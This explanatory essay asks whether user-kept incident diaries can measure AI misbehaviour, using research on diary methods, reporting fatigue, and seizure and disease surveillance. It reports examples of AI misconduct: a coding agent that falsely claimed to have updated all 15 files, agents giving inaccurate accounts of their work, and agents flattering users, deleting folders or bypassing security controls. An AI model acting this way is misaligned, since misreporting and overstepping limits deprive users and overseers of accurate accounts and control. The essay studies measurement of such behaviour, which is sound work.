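# Can user-kept incident diaries reliably measure AI misbehaviour in everyday use?

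## What an incident diary is and what it would have to measure

An incident diary is a record of the times an AI system misbehaved, which its users agree to keep for a set period. Researchers have long used diaries to study pain, moods, eating and social contact in daily life. Applied to AI, diaries could show what systems do after release, when people give them their own work, which tests on prepared tasks with no real user present cannot show.

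*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a case from Reddit. A user had given a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own, a job that touched 15 files. The agent reported that it had updated them all. The user later discovered that it had missed one: the code defined a function but never called it. Even if this user had been keeping a diary, the incident would have reached a researcher only if the false report left a trace and the user found it, saw it as misconduct rather than an ordinary bug, and stopped working to write it down.

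Misbehaviour means conduct by an AI system that departs from what its user or developer asked for or would accept, such as deceiving the user, exceeding its permissions or flattering instead of informing. A plain mistake, such as writing a faulty function, counts as an error instead. An agent that reports a file as done without having changed it has misbehaved, whatever process inside the system produced the report.

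Researchers draw this line in different places, so the same month of use would yield a different total under each of their rules. Mittal and colleagues included accounts of agents that overstepped their task or falsely claimed to have finished something, but excluded pure limits of capability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, an analysis of 20,574 logged coding sessions, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition. Of their 16,118 episodes of "misalignment", 17.82 percent involve faulty code and 22.58 percent involve an agent's inaccurate account of its own work. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) used a still broader definition, asking 12 participants to note, over two weeks, any moment when a response did not quite fit the situation.

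An incident is one occasion of misbehaviour in one session, whether or not anyone noticed it. A session is one continuous conversation or delegated task. Unnoticed incidents count so that researchers can ask how many a diary misses through inattention. Tang and colleagues worked from logs alone, so they could count an episode only where the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. That rule excludes cases where the user finds a mistake and fixes it by hand without telling the agent.

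### When the diarist writes

Diary studies differ in what sets off an entry. In event-triggered studies, diarists write an entry right after they notice an incident. In prompted studies, they write one when the study asks, usually through a phone, at a chosen or random moment. In end-of-day studies, they answer one question each evening about the whole day, from memory.

Diary methods come from psychology and medicine. *Why Researchers Should Think “Real-World”* (Reis, 2011) describes daily diaries; the experience sampling method, which dates from 1977 and collects reports several times a day; and ecological momentary assessment, a 1994 name for much the same practice in health research. All three aim to record experience before memory changes it. Reis cautions that reports made in the moment are still self-reports and depend on how the person interprets what happened. This caution applies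 fully to diaries of AI incidents.

The older studies mostly ask people about themselves, though, and nobody is better placed to report a person's mood than that person. In an incident diary, people report on an AI system instead. They see less of what they are reporting on, since much of what an agent does happens out of sight, but their reports are easier to check. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, point out that most momentary studies cannot separate a real change from a change in reporting, because doing so takes an objective measure of the thing reported. An AI session often leaves a transcript that could provide such a measure.

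Whether people make an entry when an event happens or when prompted affects what a diary records. Cobb and Gross's *Assessing Users’ Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method* reviews the usual advice that event-triggered entries suit rare and clearly defined events but require diarists to keep the task in mind all day, while prompts remind them but interrupt at bad moments. Earlier comparisons it reviews disagree on whether the two methods are interchangeable. One study of social interactions found that they produced equivalent data, but another, of feelings, found that event-triggered entries showed more pleasant and more intense emotion on average.

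Delayed discovery adds another difficulty. If a random prompt arrived just after the agent had reported its 15 files as done, the user would answer "no incident". With event-triggered entries, the user would report the missing update on finding it, perhaps days later, and would need to note which session it belonged to. An evening entry would include the incident only if the user discovered it the same day. Some studies combine methods. *Ecological Momentary Assessment Studies of Binge Eating in Non-Clinical Populations*, a 2026 review, describes designs with six random prompts a day plus extra reports around each eating episode.

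### Four links between an incident and an entry

An incident becomes a true diary entry only if it leaves something the user can see, the user notices it, the user judges it to be misbehaviour, and the user records it. Let *v*, *n*, *j* and *r* stand for the probabilities of these four steps, each taken among the incidents that got through the step before. The diary's sensitivity, *S*, is the share of real incidents that end up as entries:

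*S* = *v* × *n* × *j* × *r*

Each probability is conditional on the earlier ones, so the product is exact even if the links are not independent. The following example uses invented but not outlandish values.

| Link | Probability | Incidents left, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a visible trace | 0.80 | 800 |
| User notices it | 0.60 | 480 |
| User judges it to be misbehaviour | 0.80 | 384 |
| User records it | 0.75 | 288 |

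The diary loses 71 percent of the incidents even though no single step looks bad. A strong step cannot make up for a weak one, so if users notice 60 percent of visible incidents, sensitivity cannot exceed 0.6, however faithfully they record what they notice.

Diarists also write false entries, which describe no real incident. For example, a user might forget having asked an agent to do something and record it as misbehaviour. If *N* is the number of real incidents and *F* the number of false entries, the diary contains *N* × *S* + *F* entries. Suppose it has 288 true entries and 72 false ones. Its precision, the share of entries that describe real incidents, is then 288/360, or 0.8.

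Epidemiologists have counted infections with a model of this kind for years. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (2011) describes a "surveillance chain": the ill person must seek care, someone must submit a specimen, the laboratory must test for the right microbe and find it, and the result must reach the authorities. A break at any step removes the illness from the count. *Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection, Guangdong Province, China, 2012* measured several of these steps. Of people with diarrhoea, 38.6 percent sought care; hospitals took samples from 45.3 percent of registered cases and tested 29.9 percent of the samples. Multiplying these shares suggests that about 5 percent of cases were tested, and the laboratory still had to find the microbe.

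Some evidence on the links that depend on the observer comes from outside AI. In *Implementation of Self-Initiated Event-Contingent Ecological Momentary Assessment for Environmental Exposures*, Neely and Ström (2026) asked people in northern Sweden to report every unpleasant sound or smell through an app for three months, without reminders. They describe almost the same sequence, in which participants must notice the event, decide that it is worth reporting, interrupt what they are doing, and complete the entry. Among participants who used the app at all, 14 of 15 with a self-reported sensitivity to sounds or smells, and 14 of 22 without one, later said that they had left out at least one event. They most often said they had forgotten. Those answers also come from memory, so they show that events went missing but not how many.

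People can leave out more incidents because they don't judge them reportable than because they forget them. Even hospital staff, who are trained and have a duty to report, leave out many events for this reason. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a review by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), estimated that hospital systems captured 14 percent of the harm events experienced by patients in the public Medicare programme. Administrators classified 61 percent of the rest as events that staff had not perceived as reportable. In a later review by the same office, summarised in Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm.

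For AI agents, the weakest step may come earlier, when the user has to notice the failure. Mittal and colleagues had 73 experienced users rate 23 kinds of failure, and the users tended to expect the more severe kinds to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing). The study did not test what the users actually noticed. If their ratings are roughly right, a diary is least sensitive to the most severe incidents.

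### How the count can move while the AI stays the same

Suppose that newspapers spend a week covering agents that misreport their work, and diarists start opening the files. If the probability of noticing an incident rises from 0.60 to 0.75, sensitivity rises from 0.288 to 0.36. 1,000 incidents then yield 360 true entries instead of 288, an increase of a quarter, although the AI has not changed. An update that lists every altered file on screen would also increase true entries by making incidents more visible, and a shorter form would do so by making diarists more likely to record what they notice.

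An improvement can also leave the number of entries unchanged. If the developer cuts incidents from 1,000 to 800 in the same week that users start noticing a larger share of them, the diary will contain 800 × 0.36 = 288 true entries, as many as before.

A change in the mix of incidents has a similar effect, even when users record each kind as reliably as before. If a diary has a sensitivity of 0.5 for ignored explicit instructions and 0.1 for bypassed security controls, 500 incidents of each produce 300 entries. If the AI instead ignores instructions 200 times and bypasses controls 800 times, the total is still 1,000 incidents, but the diary has only 180 entries. Entries fall by 40 percent even though the AI's conduct has arguably got worse. A study therefore needs a separate sensitivity figure for each kind of misbehaviour.

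To measure either quantity, a researcher needs a reference standard, an independent record to check the entries against, such as a transcript that a trained reviewer has read together with the user's original request. Precision takes less work to measure because the reviewer needs to read only the sessions that produced an entry. To measure sensitivity, the reviewer must also read sessions for which the diarist wrote nothing. The CDC, the US public health agency, similarly notes in its 2001 guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance that measuring sensitivity usually requires data from outside the system. A transcript is still an imperfect standard because it may contain the agent's claim about 15 files without the files themselves, and it cannot show what the user would have accepted if asked.

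A rate also needs a denominator, the number of sessions in which an incident could have occurred. If the 1,000 incidents arose in 20,000 sessions, the true rate is 5 per 100 sessions, while the 360 raw diary entries give a rate of 1.8. If people then run 30,000 sessions with an unchanged system, the entries rise to 540 only because people used the system more. An event-triggered diary doesn't record uneventful sessions, so researchers have to count them another way.

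Prompted entries give the researcher a denominator, the number of prompts answered, but they capture few incidents. Suppose 5 percent of sessions contain an incident, and a study asks each diarist about their latest session four times a day for two weeks. The 56 prompts will cover 2.8 incidents on average. Even if diarists answer every prompt, they will report only about one incident each on average, given the table's values for visibility, noticing and judgement.

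### Five claims that a diary might support

The easiest claim for a diary to support is that a behaviour exists. One true entry is enough, even if the diary misses most incidents. A reviewer can use the session record to determine whether that entry is true. The account of the 15 files would be enough if the user had kept the agent's report and the unchanged file.

Claims about what kinds of misbehaviour exist require more: many users, varied tasks, and some chance that each kind gets through all four links. Mittal and colleagues built their list of 23 kinds from 163,487 Reddit posts, and a large, uneven collection served that purpose well. It did not show how common each kind was. How often a kind appeared in the posts had almost no relation to the share of participants who said they had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03). A kind that leaves no visible trace will also be missing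 from the list, however long collection continues.

A trend is a change in how often misbehaviour occurs. According to the CDC guidelines, an insensitive system can still monitor trends "as long as the sensitivity remains reasonably constant over time", though heightened awareness is among the things that can change it. Precision and the number of sessions must also stay constant, or the researcher must measure how they changed. Diaries seldom offer such stability. In Neely and Ström's study, reports declined after the first weeks, and Neely and Ström could not attribute the decline to one cause. There may have been fewer events, a higher threshold for reporting, more forgotten entries or less interest in the study.

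To claim a rate, such as 5 incidents per 100 sessions, a researcher needs the session count and actual values for sensitivity and precision, taken from the same kind of users and the same kinds of incident. A simple formula can then correct the raw number. Without those values, 360 entries could reflect 1,000 incidents at a sensitivity of 0.288 or 5,760 incidents at a sensitivity of 0.05.

The hardest claim to support with a diary is that no incidents happened. If diarists record each incident independently with probability *S*, the diary's sensitivity, the chance that *k* incidents leave no entry at all is (1 − *S*)^*k*. At a sensitivity of 0.288, nine incidents would all go unrecorded less than 5 percent of the time, so an empty diary suggests that there were fewer than nine. At 0.05, it takes 59 incidents for that chance to fall below 5 percent, and at zero an empty diary is no evidence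 at all. A diary can also be empty for more than one reason. Of the 67 people who completed Neely and Ström's study without sending a report, 28 said that they had met no unpleasant sound or smell and 16 said that they had met at least one but not recorded it, and the two groups look the same in the app's data.

### Where the familiar problems of diaries enter

Reactivity is a change in behaviour, attention or reporting caused by being asked to keep a diary. Stone and colleagues separate changes in what people do from changes in what they report, a distinction that also applies to AI incident diaries. A diarist who starts checking every file is more likely to notice incidents, which affects the noticing link. A diarist who starts writing more careful instructions, or stops delegating risky jobs, changes the number of incidents, which lies outside the four links. Repetition can also affect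 the judging link. Stone and colleagues cite work in which people applied a stricter standard as they answered more items on an anxiety questionnaire. Similarly, a diarist who has seen 20 flattering replies may no longer count the twenty-first.

Recall bias is systematic error from reliance on memory, and it mainly affects the recording link. It grows with the gap between noticing and writing, so it affects end-of-day entries more than event-triggered ones. It can also affect the judging link if a user who has since repaired the damage remembers a false report as a small bug. Recording incidents promptly does not prevent losses at the visibility and noticing links, because users cannot record what they never saw.

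Diary fatigue, the decline in the number or quality of entries as the burden accumulates, also mostly affects recording. If the probability of recording drops from 0.75 to 0.50 by the last week, the diary's sensitivity drops from 0.288 to 0.192. True entries then fall by a third, and misbehaviour appears to decline even if its actual rate is constant. Careless entries lower precision at the same time and may partly offset the fall in total entries.

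Selective reporting happens after people notice an incident, when they judge it and decide whether to record it. They write down a deleted folder but leave out flattery, so the proportions of incidents in the diary differ from those in real use. Selection also occurs between people, because some never make an entry. Of the 143 people who received access to Neely and Ström's app, 44 ever sent a report.

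## Experiments on how diary-keeping changes and tires the people who do it

Keeping a diary can change the person who keeps it. To measure the change, researchers need to randomly assign people to keep different diaries or none. Psychologists have run such experiments on pain, mood and other inner states, and in most of them, recording more often made little difference to what people reported feeling. Long forms and forms that appear only after someone answers "yes" did more harm.

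### Changed conduct and changed reports

In their 2026 review, Stone and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reactivity, changes in what people do and changes in what they record. Someone who logs snacks may start to eat fewer of them, while someone else may eat as before but stop recording some snacks. Both diaries show a decline, although only the first person's eating has changed. A single study can contain both kinds of reactivity.

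If keeping a diary changes how people behave, their entries may be accurate for the study weeks but still be a poor guide to ordinary weeks. Entries are inaccurate even for the study weeks if people change only what they report.

Distinguishing a real change from a change in reporting requires a second source of information. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, cite a study of families in which parents reported more conflict and more warmth with their children over time, while the children reported no such change in the same relationship. The parents' reporting may therefore have shifted more than the relationship did, but the two sets of reports are not enough to establish which is more accurate.

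### Experiments that vary how often people record

Stone, Broderick and colleagues (2003) randomised 91 people with chronic pain to four groups. For two weeks, one group kept no diary and the others answered 3, 6 or 12 prompts a day on an electronic device. The researchers found little sign that the diarists' pain rose over the two weeks, or that their weekly recollections of pain differed from those of the group without a diary. Either result would have suggested that paying attention to pain makes it worse.

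Few experiments include a group that keeps no diary, so this one is unusually useful. But that group gave no momentary reports, so it could be compared with the diarists only on what people remembered of the week. With about 23 people per group, the experiment could have detected a large effect but might well have missed a small one.

Ottenstein and colleagues studied emotional clarity, meaning how readily people can identify and name what they feel. They prompted 313 students either three or nine times a day for a week, expecting clarity to grow faster with more practice. Clarity rose during the week, but by about the same amount in both groups. Mood showed no overall trend.

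One explanation is that a few questions a day are enough to make people clearer about their feelings, and further questions add nothing. Another is that the students simply got used to the questionnaire. The researchers measured clarity by asking how easy and how certain the students had found it to rate their mood, and rating scales get easier with practice. The nine-prompt group also answered the clarity questions at only three of its daily prompts, so it got more practice at rating mood but no more at rating clarity. Because every student received prompts, the experiment cannot show what would have happened without them.

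What people record could matter more than how often they record it. De Vuyst, Dejonckheere and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* with 90 students in three groups of 30. Ten times a day for a week, one group rated only positive emotions such as joy and pride, another rated only negative ones such as anger and sadness, and a control group rated bodily states such as thirst, itching and cold. None of the ratings reliably rose or fell over the week, and the trends did not differ between groups.

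The same students filled in a depression questionnaire before and after the week and again a month later. Their scores fell, including among those who rated their thirst, and the drop did not differ reliably between the groups. If De Vuyst and colleagues had studied only the students who rated their emotions, they might have credited the diary with relieving depression.

That improvement could still come from taking part, since all 90 carried a study phone. It could also be initial elevation, the tendency of people to report more of something the first time they answer than they do later, for no apparent reason. Stone and colleagues' 2026 review cites four studies that found small to medium effects for negative states and a study of several thousand college students that found a strong one, along with some evidence against initial elevation. In an incident diary, initial elevation would produce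 more reports in the first week than in the second, and a developer could easily mistake the drop for the benefit of an update.

The effects of keeping a diary also seem to depend heavily on who is recording and what they record, so an average can hide changes in opposite directions. Conner and Reid asked 162 people to rate their happiness one, three or six times a day for 13 days. According to Ottenstein and colleagues, people low in depression or neuroticism became happier when they answered often, while people high in either became happier when they answered seldom. Other studies they review link repeated questioning to rises in alcohol use, misuse of prescription drugs and suicidality among teenagers, although most found no reactivity.

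Nearly all these experiments compare one diary with another. If joining a study changes people and extra prompts don't change them further, every group changes equally and the comparison shows no difference. Finding no difference between three prompts and nine is therefore little evidence about whether three prompts differ from none.

### Checking the reports against a device

Reports of physical movement can be checked against an independent record, unlike reports of feelings. Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, followed 315 American adults who wore a motion sensor on the thigh for seven days and answered five prompts a day. The prompts asked about either the past 5 minutes or the past 120, chosen at random.

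People in both groups reported far more activity than the sensor recorded, partly because the sensor counted only stepping. Over-reporting by a constant amount would not distort a trend, so Toledo and colleagues checked whether the gap between reported and recorded activity changed over time.

| Recall window | Gap on first day | Gap on fourth day | Gap on seventh day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 15.2 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
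| 5 minutes | 20.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |

*Minutes of activity reported per hour, less the minutes the sensor registered.*

In the 120-minute group, the gap shrank by more than three minutes and then partly reopened. The sensor readings stayed fairly level throughout, so these people had changed their reporting while hardly changing how they moved. The researchers found no statistically detectable trend in the 5-minute group.

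The experiment gives stronger evidence that reporting can drift within days than that a shorter recall window prevents the drift. Between the first day and the last, the gap narrowed by similar amounts in both groups, 1.5 minutes in the 120-minute group and 1.7 in the 5-minute group. The groups differed in how the gap changed over time, with a dip and rebound in one group and a slow decline in the other. The 5-minute estimates were also less precise.

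The evidence suggests that people change their behaviour only briefly, if at all, when a study tracks it. Toledo and colleagues cite a ten-day study in which women at raised risk of heart disease took about 796 more steps on the first day than on later ones, and another in which older adults sat less for the first two or three days. They found little of this in their own sensor data. But everyone in their study wore a sensor and answered prompts, so they would have missed a change that lasted the whole study, such as a participant resolving to walk half an hour every day.

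### Why studies without randomisation show less

*Examining reactivity to intensive longitudinal ecological momentary assessment* (Cajita, Rathbun and colleagues, 2023) followed 132 people for 12 months. They answered an average of 1,062 random prompts about eating, mood and temptation, typically taking 20 seconds on each. People who answered more prompts did not change more in restraint, tendency to overeat or susceptibility to hunger, all measured by questionnaire. Cajita and colleagues concluded that researchers can use frequent prompts with minimal concern about reactivity.

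The study's design does not fully support its conclusion. All 132 people were in a weight-loss programme that had them record their food, activity and weight every day. Their restraint scores rose from 10.6 to 15.5 in the first six months, and any effect of daily food records on that rise would have applied to everyone. The study shows that extra prompts added little for people already watching what they ate.

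The main analysis also relied on the number of prompts people completed, which they partly controlled. Someone who answers 1,300 prompts in a year probably differs from someone who answers 700 in other ways, such as conscientiousness or free time. The researchers had randomly varied how many prompts they sent, and a check using the number sent found no association either. This check is stronger evidence, but it still compares more prompts with fewer, not with none.

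If all participants keep the same diary, a study can only compare their earlier reports with their later ones, and a difference could have many causes. In *The feasibility of using ecological momentary assessment*, a 30-day study of adults with spina bifida, reports of urinary incontinence fell by 2.1 percent between the first day and the last. Participants might have managed their condition better because they were paying attention to it, or they might have become less careful about reporting. A comparison group that started a month later could have helped to separate these explanations from ordinary changes over the month.

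Asking diarists whether the diary affected them does not solve the problem. In *Electronic diary assessment of pain-related variables* (2005), 73 percent of 71 patients with chronic jaw pain said it had. People can be right that recording made them think about their pain, but they may not know what their pain would have been without the diary.

### How recording wears people out

Researchers usually track fatigue through compliance, the share of requested entries that people complete. In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2022) randomised 163 students to receive a questionnaire of 30 or 60 items three, six or nine times a day for 14 days. Doubling the length raised the reported burden of each questionnaire by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale and slightly lowered the attention students reported paying. For a woman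 prompted three times a day, the estimated chance of completing a questionnaire was 89 percent with the short version and 84 percent with the long one.

More prompts had no such effect, which surprised the researchers. Pay may explain part of this, because students with three prompts a day received 40 euros and those with nine received 80. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* (Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke, 2021) reports a similar experiment in which both groups were paid the same. Students with nine prompts a day felt more burdened than those with three, but answered about as large a share of them. These were the same 313 students whose emotional clarity Ottenstein and colleagues later analysed. In Stone and colleagues' 2003 study of pain patients, those with more prompts also felt more burdened, but compliance was at least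 94 percent whatever the number of prompts.

The evidence on questionnaire length is less clear. In a second experiment, Hasselhorn and colleagues gave 282 students either 33 or 82 items three times a day for two weeks. The longer questionnaire didn't affect how burdened the students felt or how many questionnaires they completed. But it made their mood ratings vary less from one occasion to the next and weakened the link between their mood and how outgoing they felt, so their answers may have been less informative.

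People become less likely to complete entries as a study goes on, whatever its design. Eisele and colleagues estimated that the chance of completing the short questionnaire fell from 91 percent on the first day to 84 percent on the fourteenth, slightly more than the drop from doubling the questionnaire's length. The students did not report feeling more burdened as the days went by, so a researcher who relied on complaints would have missed the decline.

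People can also keep responding to prompts while the quality of their answers drops. Stone and colleagues' 2026 review describes 706 adults whose time per questionnaire fell by 32 percent within a week, most steeply over the first nine prompts. Some of that is practice, since people read familiar questions faster. But in another study cited in the review, the share of answers given implausibly fast rose from 3 to 8 percent over 49 prompts. Toledo and colleagues mention an analysis of nine clinical studies, with 454 participants, in which people kept answering about 80 percent of prompts but became more careless. In a prompted incident diary, a user could tap "no incident" without thinking about the last session and still count as fully compliant.

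Missed prompts bias a diary most when they coincide with the incidents it is meant to record. In Eisele and colleagues' study, students gave reasons for 273 of their 2,366 missed prompts. They had been unable to respond in 70 percent of those 273 cases and too stressed in 7 percent. Suppose that an AI user receives 100 prompts, 10 of them after sessions with an incident the user would report. If the user answers 90 percent of the prompts after ordinary sessions but only 60 percent after sessions with an incident, for example because they are busy restoring a deleted folder, the diary will show incidents in 6 of 87 answers. That rate is 6.9 percent instead of 10 percent, even though overall compliance is a respectable 87 percent.

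Experiments on compliance are small, so researchers have also pooled figures from hundreds of studies. Wrzus and Neubauer (2022) did one such meta-analysis, *Ecological momentary assessment*, because little was known about how a study's design predicts compliance and dropout. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021) covered 488 studies and found lower compliance in those with more days and more total entries. This fits the decline that Eisele and colleagues saw over two weeks. However, comparisons between studies are weaker evidence than experiments, because researchers who plan a demanding schedule often compensate by shortening the form or paying participants more.

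Reported compliance tends to be high on average, but individual studies can fall well below the average. *Understanding health behaviours in context*, a review of studies of exercise, diet, drinking, smoking and sexual health, found average compliance of 81.4 percent. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, a nine-day study in four European countries, 626 adults received an average of between 11 and 12 surveys a day and answered 63.4 percent, with lower rates at weekends. Such percentages are also accurate only if people make entries when they say they did, and *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003) documented that people with paper diaries can fill in missed entries afterwards.

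These figures are hard to apply to event-triggered diaries. A researcher who sends 100 prompts and receives 80 answers knows that 20 are missing, but can't count the missing entries when users must start each one themselves. The European study did use event-triggered surveys, and people answered them somewhat more readily than surveys sent at random times, but an activity tracker detected the sitting or walking and sent the survey. An AI user has no such reminder. Starting an entry unprompted may also be harder than answering a prompt. *Perceived Burden and Response Rates of Ecological Momentary Assessment for Daily Stress*, a bachelor's thesis and therefore weak evidence, found that participants rated self-initiated stress reports as the most burdensome part of the study, ahead of the evening questionnaire.

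### When "yes" brings more questions

Surveys often use filter questions, such as "Did you buy any furniture this year?", to decide who gets further questions about price, date and shop. An interviewer can ask the follow-ups straight after each "yes", or ask all the filter questions first and the follow-ups later. People say "yes" more often when all the filter questions come first.

Two explanations fit that difference. People who get the follow-ups immediately may learn that answering "yes" takes more time and start to deny things that are true. Or people may like to agree, and so give some false yeses when filter questions come one after another. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, ran a telephone survey to decide between these explanations. They had good administrative records on the matters it covered, so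 they could check whether individual answers were true.

The records strongly supported the explanation that people learn to say "no", and gave less support to the explanation that they like to agree. Putting the filters first produced more accurate answers. Eckman and colleagues add that the under-reporting did not always occur, so the experiment shows that the tendency is real but not how large it would be in other settings.

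An incident diary can easily give users the same reason to answer "no" falsely. A user who reports an incident may have to describe the task, classify the misbehaviour, rate the harm and attach a transcript, while a user who answers "no" is finished. People in the telephone survey had only one interview to learn that "no" saves work, whereas diarists have weeks. The temptation is greater still with event-triggered entries, because users can avoid the work by not making an entry, without having to give a false answer.

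The loss would not fall evenly. Take an invented case in which each form needs three minutes and a user will spend no more than 15 minutes a week on the diary. Let *k* be the number of incidents that the user has noticed that week and judged to be misbehaviour. The user then records all of them up to five and no more than five after that:

entries = min(*k*, 5)

A light user who meets 2 incidents records both, while a heavy user who meets 20 records only 5. The heavy user has met ten times as many incidents but recorded only two and a half times as many. If the AI gets worse and the heavy user meets 40 incidents, the diary still contains 5. The probability of recording an incident, which was treated as a single number in the earlier chain of four links, therefore falls from 1 to 0.25 and then to 0.125 as misbehaviour becomes more common.

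Real people do not stop recording at a fixed minute, so the flattening would be gentler than this. It would still be worst among people who encounter the most misbehaviour, and in the weeks when there is most to record. It is also unclear which incidents they would leave out. They might skip minor ones to save their effort for serious ones, or skip serious ones because a deleted database takes longer to explain than a flattering reply.

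### What carries over to people who log AI incidents

The participants in these experiments were pain patients, students and dieters, so the results apply to AI users only by analogy. The analogy is weakest on whether keeping a diary makes people notice more incidents. People feel pain without looking for it, but a user whose agent has falsely reported finishing a job has to check the work to find out, and keeping a diary gives them a reason to check. The reassuring results on pain and mood are therefore weak evidence of whether diarists would check an AI system's work more closely.

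The closest parallel in form is a diary of involuntary events. *Frequency of Intrusions and Appraisal of Related Distress After Analogue Trauma* compared recording intrusive memories as each one occurred, once a day or five times a day after a laboratory imitation of trauma. People in all three groups said that the diary had affected them only a little. Those who reported more memories tended to report a greater effect (a rank correlation of 0.25). Recording might have brought on memories or made people more alert to them, but people with more memories also had more recording to do, and so more opportunity to feel its effects.

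The studies of movement give some reason to expect that AI users would check more at first, and so record more entries, but that this extra effort would fade within days. They don't show that a habit of checking would fade as fast as a temporary increase in walking. A user who finds one false report in the first week may keep opening files to check from then on.

If keeping a diary led people to instruct an AI more carefully and delegate less to it, they would tend to have fewer incidents to record. Weight-loss programmes ask people to record their food and activity precisely because doing so can change their behaviour. The studies with sensors and eating questionnaires found no large lasting effect from added prompts, but they could not rule out an effect that began on the first day and stayed constant.

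There is better evidence for fatigue, which reduces the number of incidents people record. Compliance fell over two weeks in Eisele and colleagues' experiment, people in several studies answered faster or more carelessly over time, and Eckman and colleagues found respondents denying things that their records confirmed. Initial elevation would make the decline steeper by raising the first entries. The number of incidents recorded in a diary is therefore likely to start high and fall even if the AI system never changes.

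A falling count therefore deserves more suspicion than a rising one, because an increase in the fourth week has to outweigh the usual downward drift in reporting. An increase could still come from the diarists, since practice may make them quicker to recognise misbehaviour, much as the students in Ottenstein and colleagues' study became surer of their moods. Evidence from other fields doesn't justify a fixed correction, or even show whether a diary's total is higher or lower than the same users would have recorded if their habits had not changed.

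People who use an AI system produce transcripts even if they don't log incidents, whereas the pain patients without a diary in the 2003 experiment left no record of their pain from hour to hour. A researcher could randomise how intensively people log, or when they start, and use the transcripts to compare how often each group delegates a task, how it words its instructions and how often it asks the system to show its work. The transcripts would not show checks that users make outside the system, such as opening a file in another program.

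## Diaries checked against an independent record

Checking a diary's accuracy requires a record that the diarist cannot alter, such as a sensor log or a brain recording, because the diary itself does not show which events are missing or when the entries were written. Someone who fills in a whole week on Sunday night can give every entry a plausible time.

### Sensors hidden in paper diaries

*Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* reports a study in which people with chronic pain had to make three diary entries a day at set times for 21 days. Some used a paper diary in a binder with hidden sensors that logged when they opened it. Others used an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry.

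The patients with paper diaries handed in cards for 90 percent of the set times, about 57 of 63. According to the sensors, they made only 11 percent of their entries, about 7, within 15 minutes of the set time. On 32 percent of days they never opened the binder, yet they handed in more than 90 percent of the cards for those days. Patients with the electronic diary made 94 percent of their entries on time.

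The sensors showed that some people claimed to have written entries when they had not. They could not show whether the pain ratings were wrong, since a patient may remember the morning's pain well at bedtime. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of paper, because the electronic diary had extra features to keep people on schedule.

Other researchers have had better results with paper diaries. In *Paper or plastic?*, Green, Rafaeli and colleagues (2006) signalled diarists at random moments. The completion times the diarists wrote down matched the signals too closely for them to have plausibly made the times up. In two further studies, paper and electronic diaries produced equivalent data, with minor exceptions. So paper diarists do not always fake their entries, but a researcher cannot tell from the finished pages alone whether they did.

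People sometimes invent the content of an entry as well as its time. *Peak flow diaries in childhood asthma are unreliable* compared children's written records of how fast they could breathe out with electronically stored readings. Compliance was 95.7 percent in the written diaries and 77.1 percent in the electronic records. The share of correct entries fell from 56 percent in the first week to under 50 percent in the last, mainly because the children invented more readings. Some children's wrong entries were too high on average and others' were too low, so no single adjustment would have corrected them.

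### Seizures that patients leave out

Epilepsy allows a fuller check because researchers can verify whether each event happened. Doctors commonly ask people with epilepsy to keep a diary of their seizures, which are episodes of abnormal electrical activity in the brain. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records this activity through electrodes. It is an unusually good reference standard for an incident diary because a specialist can compare the two one seizure at a time.

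Some researchers have called seizure diaries reliable without checking them against an independent record. Egenasi, Moodley and colleagues (2022), in *Current norms and practices in using a seizure diary for managing epilepsy*, reviewed 23 articles and found many researchers who doubted patients' counts and a few who trusted them. One of the favourable studies had tested whether estimates from 32 people stayed consistent across time, methods and observers. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, because a patient who sleeps through her seizures will leave them out of both her diary and an interview.

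*Epilepsy: accuracy of patient seizure counts* (Hoppe, Poepel and Elger, 2007) compared the diaries of 91 hospital patients with video and EEG recordings of 582 seizures. The patients left out more than half of the seizures, and the share they left out varied greatly with the kind of seizure.

| Seizures | Share that patients left out | Share that the median patient recorded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55.5% | 33.3% |
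| With awareness preserved | 26.2% | 66.7% |
| With awareness impaired | 73.2% | 0% |
| Spreading into a convulsion | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| During sleep | 85.8% | – |
| While awake | 32.0% | – |

At least half of the patients who had seizures with impaired awareness recorded none of them. These seizures disrupt the awareness a person needs to notice and remember them, so the omissions are systematic and a longer study would not average them out.

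Hoppe and colleagues asked every patient to record seizures and also tested daily reminders on a randomly chosen group. The reminders made no detectable difference. The researchers concluded that patients fail to record seizures because they don't know they have had them. A reminder can help with recording, but most of the unrecorded seizures were lost at noticing, which comes earlier in the four links between an incident and an entry.

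The experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit. An earlier report on the project, *How Reliable Is Seizure Documentation of Patients with Epilepsy?* (Poepel, Hoppe and colleagues, 2006), found that reminded patients recorded more of their seizures, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also found that omissions varied widely among the 95 patients, of whom 36 recorded every seizure, 18 recorded some and 41 recorded none.

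Sleep made less difference in a later study. Zabler, Swinnen and colleagues (2024) found in *High precision in epileptic seizure self-reporting with an app diary* that hospital patients recorded 44 percent of the seizures that began in sleep and 71 percent of those that began while they were awake, compared with 14 and 68 percent in Hoppe and colleagues' study. Zabler and colleagues found no link between awareness and recording, but they excluded 50 seizures from that analysis because they could not classify the patient's awareness.

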